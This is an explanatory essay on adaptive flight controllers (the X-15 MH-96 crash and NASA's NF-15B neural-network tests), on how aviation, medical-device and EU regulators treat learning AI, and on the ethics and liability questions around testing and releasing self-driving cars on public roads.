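A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and dropped it. On its highest flights, the X-15 climbed above nearly all the atmosphere and then glided back to a runway. Its tail surfaces had a strong effect in thick air but almost none at the top of the climb, so a control setting that suited one part of a flight was wrong for another.

Engineers call this setting the *gain*, which is how far the controller moves a surface in response to a given error. With a gain of 0.5, for example, the controller would respond to an unwanted roll of 4 degrees a second by moving the surfaces 2 degrees. The controller needs a high gain in thin air. But if the gain is too high, each correction overshoots and triggers another in the opposite direction, so the aircraft starts to oscillate.

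On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that set its own gains for pitch, roll and yaw. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked in pitch and roll:

1. The controller converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation.
2. It compared this with the measured rate and moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference, multiplied by the gain.
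3. It measured small oscillations in its own commands, which grow as the system approaches instability.
4. If the oscillations were weaker than a preset level, it raised the gain. If they were stronger, it lowered the gain.

The MH-96 found the right gain by pushing the aircraft towards the edge of instability, which is somewhat like exploration. But it did not learn in the modern sense. It had no training data or reward, and it adjusted only its gains, using a fixed rule. It was more like a car that estimates its tyres' grip than one that changes its driving policy.

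The MH-96 flew 65 times, as high as 354,200 feet. Pilots preferred it to fixed gains in thin air and rated the two about equally elsewhere. It also concealed changes in the aircraft. When electronic components failed in flight, pilots generally didn't notice, partly because the gains compensated. They also lost familiar cues, since the stick no longer felt different as the aircraft slowed to land.

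The controller had two weaknesses that mattered later. First, the gain rose to its maximum in thin air, and slack in the mechanical linkage could delay its decrease as the air thickened again. Second, large commands could produce strong, slow signals that masked the small oscillations the controller was measuring, causing it to raise the gain when it should have lowered it. On two flights, pitch corrections used all the available movement of the tail surfaces, which also controlled roll, so the pilot briefly lost roll control.

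### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed Major Michael Adams's seventh X-15 flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, during which the aircraft banks too far and starts drifting to the right |
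| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | He takes direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:25 | The flight controller tells him he is in "real good shape" |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports that he is in a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin, upside down in a steep dive |
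| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces rapidly back and forth |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees off course when it reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. Within 30 seconds it was descending sideways. Nobody on the ground knew, because the control room had no display of the aircraft's heading.

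When the spin ended at 118,000 feet, Adams still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. But the MH-96 began to oscillate, which kept it from reducing the pitch gain as the air thickened. The control surfaces swung to their limits at 26 degrees a second, the fastest they could move. At about 65,000 feet, forces of more than 15 g tore the aircraft apart, killing Adams.

### Pilot, displays or controller

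The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift off course because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo. It found that the electrical fault had degraded the controls and added to his workload, and that the MH-96 had then caused the break-up. Its two main recommendations were to put a heading display in the control room and to screen X-15 pilots for susceptibility to vertigo. Neither concerned the adaptive controller, and the crash had destroyed the only X-15 fitted with one.

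Barshi and his co-authors, writing decades later, put much less blame on Adams. His main instrument had two modes, and his responses suggest that he read it as if it were in the other mode, so he may have been correcting an error that the aircraft did not have. They found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. They blamed managers for not requiring tests of the experiment's motor before it flew, and ground controllers for continuing the flight despite warning lights and erratic data.

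They agree with the board that the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain. As the last protection against this, Adams was supposed to switch it off when he took manual control. Doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation, but he was overloaded and seems to have forgotten.

Control engineers have focused on the design of the MH-96 controller. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), using a reconstruction of the controller. They represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted off course by about 15 degrees, went into a spinning dive and never recovered. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed its flight.

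Unlike the MH-96, the modern design can calculate how much of the error arises because a control surface has reached the limit of its movement, and it adapts only to the rest.

The simulation by Dydek and colleagues shows that better adaptive controllers can cope with a fault that defeats the MH-96. It does not support their stronger conclusion that, with such a controller, all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe. They assumed the 80% loss, and in the NASA timeline the electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. A simple program stood in for the pilot, so the simulation could not include a misread instrument.

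*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA remained interested in adaptive control after the crash. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, its Moon rocket, that borrows concepts from the X-15.

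### A neural network in an F-15

In 2006 NASA let a neural network learn in real time aboard a modified F-15 fighter, as *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes. The aim was to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. The network added corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. It was tiny by modern standards, and its output was essentially a weighted sum of a few inputs. About 80 times a second, it adjusted its weights according to the rule

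rate of change of W = −G · (e · B + L · |e| · W)

Here W stands for the weights, e for the error in the aircraft's response, and B for the inputs. G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weights back towards zero so that they don't grow without limit. The network learned online but did not explore, because it only reacted to errors.

Because the network ran on a single computer with no backup, Larson, Burken and colleagues added safeguards in case it suddenly commanded a control surface to move all the way in one direction (*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*). The first safeguard returned the aircraft to conventional control if it left a set range of speeds, altitudes, angles and forces. In simulation, this was too slow. It switched the network off at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

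They then added a "floating limiter", a window that slowly followed the network's commands. Inside the window, the network could change its commands at any speed. If a command kept pushing against the edge, the limiter slowed it down and signalled the network to stop learning. If this continued for between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds, depending on the direction of movement, the conventional controls took over. In the same simulated failure, the force peaked at about 2.3 g.

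The engineers simulated such failures at half-second intervals throughout each test manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They generally did not fly a manoeuvre if a failure could put more than 80% of the design limit load on the airframe. According to a summary by Bosworth, the safeguards switched the network off in flight only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

In one series of tests, the software froze one of the two large tail surfaces, so that pulling back on the stick also made the aircraft roll. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold their position, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*).

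| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

The network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but in two of the tests the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll when Pilot B flew it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced this to one weight that fed the aircraft's roll back into its pitch control. Increasing another weight would have fixed the problem. But the engineers had programmed the network to ignore small errors so that it wouldn't keep adapting to trivial ones, and the roll errors were small enough that the network left them uncorrected.

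When a person and a controller adapt to each other at the same time, it is also hard to tell which of them caused an improvement. Pilot A's first two scores improved from 5 to 3 with the network off, because the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft.

Other tests made the aircraft less stable in pitch. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports that the network increased the margin of stability, but that its weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring. This is a problem for anyone who has to approve such a system, because the controller may have changed a minute after passing a test. To analyse the roll problem, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes had to hold the weights at the values recorded at the end of each test, so in effect they analysed a series of fixed controllers.

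### What aviation regulators accept now

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first published a roadmap for AI safety in August 2024, according to an FAA presentation (2024). One of the roadmap's principles is to distinguish "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and to develop separate safety assurance methods for them. Engineers can assure the safety of learned AI while they design and validate the system, the agency says in a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. Learning AI could adapt in ways that worsen its performance and weaken its original safety, according to *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

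The FAA also suggests gaining early experience with AI in experimental aircraft and small drones, where it would need less assurance than in airliners. The F-15 tests similarly limited risk by using trained test pilots and a minimum altitude of 15,000 feet.

The 2024 guidance on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, similarly covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them and excludes those that learn in operation.

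SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint AI committee in 2019. Its guidelines for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as both ARP6983 and ED-324, are the industry's main standard and were still in draft six years later. The draft was open for public comment in August and September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE also planned a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, which would look for gaps in the main document. The committee therefore did not assume that its guidelines would be enough for systems trained by trial and error, even if those systems stop learning before take-off.

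### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that helps diagnose or treat patients. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorization for each significant change to a device. With a *predetermined change control plan*, it can get certain changes authorized in advance, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it the following August as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025).

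Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software* lists the three parts of such a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. In an invented example, software checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, finds 90% of them, and moves likely cases to the front of the radiologist's queue.

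The manufacturer plans to retrain the network on images from new models of X-ray machine. The network's design and the device's purpose will stay the same.

**Method.** The manufacturer sets aside 500 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 2,000 that do not, and never trains on them. It may release a new version only if that version passes three tests:

- It finds more than 88% of collapsed lungs, with 95% confidence.
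- It raises a false alarm on no more than 5% of the other X-rays.
- Its detection rate does not fall by more than 3 percentage points on any type of machine.

In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer sets out what could go wrong and how the tests would reveal it. For example, more false alarms would push urgent patients down the queue, and retraining on images from new machines could make the software worse at reading images from old ones.

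The manufacturer submits all three parts with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews them together. Suppose the first retrained version finds 460 of the 500 collapsed lungs, or 92%, and raises 80 false alarms, or 4%, so it passes the first two tests. But on one older type of machine, it finds only 85 of 100 cases, while the previous version found 90, so it fails the third test. The manufacturer can't release it, even though it is better on average. If a later version passes all three tests, the manufacturer can send it to hospitals without another application.

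Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still need a new submission. In this example, a version for newborn babies would need one, because the plan covers only the device's original purpose.

A device with such a plan does not necessarily learn in use. The X-ray software does not change between updates, like the software in a robotaxi fleet. When the FDA first proposed the approach in a 2019 discussion paper, it noted that the AI devices it had authorized typically had "locked" algorithms. But the guidance allows a plan to include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to another.

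Adaptive systems are difficult to test. If each hospital's software learned from that hospital's patients, each version would need its own test. A hospital that sees 50 collapsed lungs a year would take ten years to collect 500 cases, and by then the software would have changed many times.

### Continued learning under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act similarly permits high-risk systems, in principle, to learn after release, but only within limits assessed beforehand. A "substantial modification" normally requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

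Article 15 also requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose the X-ray software misses a collapsed lung and the radiologist, reassured by its low ranking, misses it too. The hospital then records the X-ray as healthy, and the next version learns to repeat the mistake. Developers could reduce this risk by having a second radiologist check a random sample of X-rays without seeing the software's ranking.

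The Act affects cars mainly through the requirements that the European Commission must take into account in new vehicle rules. These include Article 15, so the Commission has to consider feedback loops in cars, such as a fleet that records only the long gaps its own policy chooses. Article 43 is not included, so the Commission has no similar duty to let carmakers plan their changes in advance.

### What would carry over to cars

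A change control plan would suit fleet retraining well, especially for object-recognition software. A developer and the authority could agree once on how the developer will retrain its pedestrian detector, which tests each version must pass, and for which groups of pedestrians the developer will check performance separately. This would help settle which updates need new approval, which the UN's vehicle rules leave open.

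Such a plan would work less well for the driving policy. An X-ray stays the same whatever the software concludes, so a fixed set of images is a fair test. But traffic reacts to the car, so the authority would have to approve a simulator as well as the pass mark. A plan also tests only for failures its writers foresee, so a plan for updating Waymo's predictions could easily have missed the school-bus fault. In the X-ray example, a radiologist still looks at every image, while a robotaxi has nobody on board to check each decision.

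The F-15's floating limiter could be useful in a car that makes small corrections to its own steering, such as those for a crosswind or a heavy load. If the corrections became too large or lasted too long, the car would return to its frozen settings. But the limiter checks only the commands, and a car can make a fatal left turn with smooth steering. The F-15 also had a conventional controller that could fly the aircraft at any moment and thousands of feet in which to recover, whereas a car that has pulled out in front of a motorcycle may have no safe action left.

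Two lessons from the X-15 apply even to simple adjustments. First, a controller should stop adapting when the hardware has reached its limit. On ice, a car may slow down less than predicted because the tyres have no more grip, and adding brake pressure would only lock the wheels, which anti-lock brakes exist to prevent. Second, adaptation can hide a fault. A car that compensates for worn brakes will feel normal to its passengers until it has no more braking force to add, so it should record how much it is compensating and alert the operator well before then.

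## Whether road users may be exposed to a system that is still improving

In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were throwing rocks at Waymo's test cars and slashing their tyres. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr O'Polka, whose wife complained that nobody had asked the family whether it wanted to be "part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) use this complaint in *Dominating Risk Impositions* to ask when it is wrong to put other people at risk. Passengers accept a robotaxi's risks by getting in, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers are exposed to those risks without having agreed to them.

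Road users have not consented to the risk from human drivers either. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* observes that people widely assume driving is a permissible way to put others at risk. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, Nidhi Kalra of RAND compares self-driving cars that are still improving to teenagers who have just started driving. New drivers get a licence at a fairly low standard because they have to drive to become good at it. A comment under *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, a blog post about the ethics of robotaxis, goes further, claiming that test cars with safety drivers add less risk than new drivers do.

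A lack of consent can't make testing wrong by itself, because most driving would then be wrong too. The objection is stronger if a car adds to the normal danger of the road or takes risks in order to learn, as a car that explores does. But most of the debate is about cars with frozen models and how good they should be before release.

### The case for early release

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares a policy of allowing the sale of automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with one of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Its model estimates road deaths over time and accounts for how quickly people replace their cars, how quickly automated cars improve, how much people drive and whether ordinary cars also become safer.

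They ran 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most of them, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If sales start only in 2040, with cars that are already nearly perfect, uptake takes 30 years and the cars save 580,000 lives. (Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, at the time. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the report.)

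A rough calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose 37,000 Americans a year would die on the roads without automated cars. Suppose also that the cars' share of driving rises steadily to 80% and then stays there, taking 40 years to reach that level after an early release or 30 years after a later one.

| Release | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 2020, 10% safer than people, rising to 90% by 2035 | 777,000 |
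| 2020, 10% safer, with no later improvement | 89,000 |
| 2020, 50% more dangerous than people, improving to 90% safer by 2035 | 760,000 |
| 2025, already 90% safer | 799,000 |
| 2030, already 90% safer | 666,000 |
| 2035, already 90% safer | 533,000 |
| 2040, already 90% safer | 400,000 |

RAND's totals are higher, partly because traffic grows in its scenarios, but the ratio between early release and waiting until 2040 is almost the same.

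Early release saves so many lives mainly because the cars keep improving. RAND assumes that wide use speeds this up, because the cars learn from more roads and weather. In its two scenarios, they become nearly perfect in 15 years with wide use and 20 years without it. If they improved as fast without wide use, waiting until 2035 would still lead to about 240,000 more deaths in the rough calculation, because drivers take decades to switch. But if developers could make the cars nearly perfect within about six years without wide use, waiting would save more lives than early release.

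Waymo's experience suggests that wide use is less important for improving self-driving cars than RAND assumed. Its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, after driving less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. Simulation provided much of the learning that RAND expected to come from large numbers of cars on the road. But Chris Urmson, who used to run Google's self-driving project, told an NHTSA panel that developers need road tests to validate their prototypes, according to Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*. Some public exposure is probably unavoidable, but it can be far smaller than in RAND's early-release scenario.

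### A backlash, or a worse car than expected

Kalra and Groves acknowledge that a fatal crash could turn the public against the cars. Groves told Transport Topics that the technology might be put "on ice for 20 years". In the rough calculation, early release followed by a freeze until 2040 would be no better than waiting until 2040, and much worse than releasing a nearly perfect car in 2030. Early release would therefore be better only if the chance of such a freeze were below about 30%. The death in Tempe did not cause a freeze, but that car was a prototype, and people may be less forgiving of a product on general sale. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite research in which people would tolerate a car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but a car would have to be about 100 times as safe to be broadly accepted.

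A regulator also couldn't tell whether a new car was 10% safer without billions of miles of driving. Even then, the choice of comparison could easily hide a difference that small. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. Kalra herself says there is no accepted way to show that a car has reached a given level of safety.

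The third row of the table shows how many deaths such a mistake might cause. Cars that were 50% more dangerous than human drivers at first would cause about 1,800 extra deaths in just over five years, yet by 2070 they would have saved almost as many lives as cars that started out safer. If total lives saved were the only test, it would therefore justify releasing a car that everyone knew was worse than a human driver, though Kalra and Groves don't propose this.

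Koopman and Widen describe early release as transferring risk from future road users to present ones. Someone who dies in 2022 gains nothing from safer roads in 2060. Supporters of early release can reply that people also die when release is delayed, and that they did not agree to that risk either. This is a serious argument for releasing a car that is already safer than human drivers. It is weaker for a car that is more dangerous than they are, because the developer would knowingly increase the danger now for a benefit that might never come.

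### Fewer deaths but different victims

Total deaths can also fall while some people face more danger. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer vehicle occupants but 100 more pedestrians. In their own example, deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They would also require that the cars not shift risk onto vulnerable groups or drive negligently.

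Anyone who refuses Goodall's trade accepts 900 more deaths, so they need a reason to give the pedestrians extra weight. One reason is that the pedestrians gain nothing from the car that endangers them. Another is that developers can often avoid the choice by fixing the fault or keeping the car away from situations it handles badly, as Waymo could have done near school buses.

A comparison with older cars can also credit the software with the safety benefits of other equipment. If a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking and self-driving software to the same car, the braking might prevent so many crashes that the car's crash rate is below the national average even if the software causes some crashes. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after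 adjustment. A fairer test would compare the car with the same car driven by a person with the braking system on.

### The comparison with medical trials

Medical researchers also put people at risk to gain knowledge, but under rules that developers of automated cars mostly don't face. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, argue that road testing fits the definition of research in the Common Rule, which protects people in studies funded by the US government. Most developers use private money, so the rule doesn't bind them, and Goedicke and colleagues treat it as an ethical guide.

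| Safeguard | Medical trial | Test on a public road |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Participants agree after learning the risks | Passengers can agree, but passers-by can't |
| Independent review | An ethics committee approves the plan | Often the developer's own staff approve a release |
| Stopping | Researchers must be ready to end a harmful trial | The developer can suspend its fleet |
| Withdrawal | Participants can leave at any time | Passers-by would have to avoid the streets |
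| Compensation | Injured participants receive compensation and treatment | Crash victims can make a claim |

Consent is the hardest requirement to apply to road users. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, points out that developers can't identify everyone a new technology might affect, and that requiring everyone's consent would let one person veto something that benefits millions. He proposes approval by a democratically legitimate body instead. To stop a majority from sacrificing a minority, he adds other conditions, including special protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and a say for those affected in how the experiment is run.

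Emergency medicine has a precedent for this kind of collective approval, since researchers often can't ask unconscious patients for consent. Goedicke and colleagues explain that US rules allow such research if a review board approves it and the researchers consult the community and publish the results. Similarly, a city could hold hearings and require public reports before it admits robotaxis. But an emergency patient is already in danger and may benefit from the treatment, whereas a healthy pedestrian benefits only if the robotaxi is safer than the car it replaces.

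*Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025) argues that the difficulty goes well beyond consent. Uber could not have known that Elaine Herzberg would cross its test car's path, so it could not have offered her a chance to withdraw or checked whether she was especially vulnerable. Mollen concludes that such tests are impermissible by the usual standards of research ethics unless there are strong reasons to override those standards, and that real-world tests may need standards of their own. The paper also lists compensation among the problems, but this is less convincing for cars, because a developer usually knows whom its car has hit and the car's sensors often record the crash.

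A stopping rule would be easier to adopt. For example, a developer could agree to withdraw a new version if it has six injury crashes in its first 3 million miles. A version as safe as Waymo's current fleet would average two, and the rule would stop it by mistake about 2% of the time. The rule would stop a version as dangerous as human drivers 97% of the time, but it would stop a version with 50% more injury crashes than the current fleet only 8% of the time. It therefore protects the public better from large declines in safety than from moderate ones. An outside body would also have to enforce the rule, since a developer under commercial pressure might make an exception.

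Goedicke and colleagues also want companies to share their test data to compensate the public. If one company's car had trouble with a dangerous junction, other companies could use the data to avoid repeating the mistake. The data is commercially valuable, so companies have reason to resist. Sharing would help future road users more than anyone the car had already hurt.

The comparison with medicine is weakest when a car is safer than human drivers. A drug trial exposes participants to something they would not otherwise take, whereas a robotaxi often replaces a human-driven car on the same street. If the robotaxi is safer, it reduces the risk to passers-by, and it seems odd to require their consent to that. This argument works well for Waymo's present cars but not for untested prototypes or cars that explore.

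Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk can wrong people, even if no harm follows, when a company has unchecked power over their safety and they can't avoid or contest the risk. Even a low risk could therefore wrong them. By this standard, the Austin school district had a reasonable complaint in 2025, because it could not make Waymo keep its cars off the road when school buses were running. Making the cars safer would not fully answer this complaint. A regulator could answer it if it had the power to restrict the fleet and a duty to hear the district.

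### The German ethics commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, carmakers' executives and others to write ethical rules for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that the state may license these systems only if they promise less harm than human drivers, a condition it called a "positive balance of risks". If they meet this condition, it said, some unavoidable risk is acceptable and introducing them may even be a moral duty.

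This would allow the slightly safer cars that Kalra and Groves want to release. But the commission also says that companies may deploy automated driving functions only if they are statistically safer than human drivers, which rules out releasing a car that is more dangerous than human drivers so that it can improve later. The commission leaves open how much safer the public would want the cars to be, and how anyone could show it.

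The commission also forbids weighing one victim's life against another's, but it doesn't rule out every car that will eventually kill someone. It compares programming that minimizes injuries to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed. Such programming can be acceptable for the same reason, if it reduces every road user's risk equally. Goodall's trade fails this test because it raises pedestrians' risk. Read strictly, the test would also reject a car that reduced risk more for pedestrians than for drivers, so it makes more sense to require only that nobody's risk rises.

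In 2017 the commission took a position on learning close to the one the UN reached nine years later. It would allow "self-learning" systems, which improve themselves in operation, in safety-critical functions only once there was enough certainty that they could judge situations correctly and meet safety requirements. At the time, it could imagine them only in less critical roles, such as adapting to a driver's habits. Fleet retraining fits the commission's rules much better, because they require manufacturers to monitor and improve cars already delivered.

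### Who answers for a death

If a car kills someone through behaviour it learned in training, the people who chose the training data, the rewards, the tests, the release date and where the car would drive may share responsibility. They may do so even though no engineer wrote an instruction for the fatal action, and even if none of them could have predicted exactly what the car would do.

The argument for blaming a supervisor is that they accepted the job of preventing crashes and had the last chance to prevent this one. Prosecutors took this view of the operator in Tempe. It is convincing when the supervisor had enough warning to act. *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (2016) proposes "meaningful human control" as a basis for policy on safety and responsibility. A person with a second to correct a sudden swerve has little meaningful control, and a company that relies on that person shares the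 blame.

For driverless cars, the German commission places responsibility on the manufacturer and the operator. The manufacturer designed the system and is best able to correct it. The operator earns money from the service, chooses the streets and can suspend the fleet. Waymo does both jobs. If two companies split them, a crash in fog might be the manufacturer's fault for overstating what the car could handle, or the operator's for ignoring those limits.

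The commission doesn't think a manufacturer should be liable for every death. It compares automated driving with an airbag that kills someone by inflating improperly. The death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything it reasonably could to prevent it. For a trained policy, liability would depend on whether the developer tested for the kind of situation that led to the crash, watched for warning signs and acted on them. The standard encourages careful testing, but it could leave a victim's family without compensation after an unforeseeable failure, unless insurance or a fund pays regardless of fault.

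A court could also judge the driving itself. Negligence means taking less care than a person of ordinary prudence would in the same circumstances, and Koopman and Widen want to hold computer drivers to that standard. A victim would then only have to show that a careful driver would not have done what the car did, without explaining why a neural network chose the action. An exploratory error would almost always fail this test. A person who pulled out in front of a motorcycle to see what would happen would be reckless, and a company that programmed its cars to do so would have chosen that risk in advance.

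Responsibility would be harder to divide if cars learned from their owners. Suppose a car copies its owner's habit of following too closely and then hits the vehicle in front. The owner set a bad example, but the manufacturer let the car learn from it and could have set a minimum distance. To divide the blame, a court would need a record of what the car had learned, what limits applied and whether the owner knew the car's behaviour had changed.
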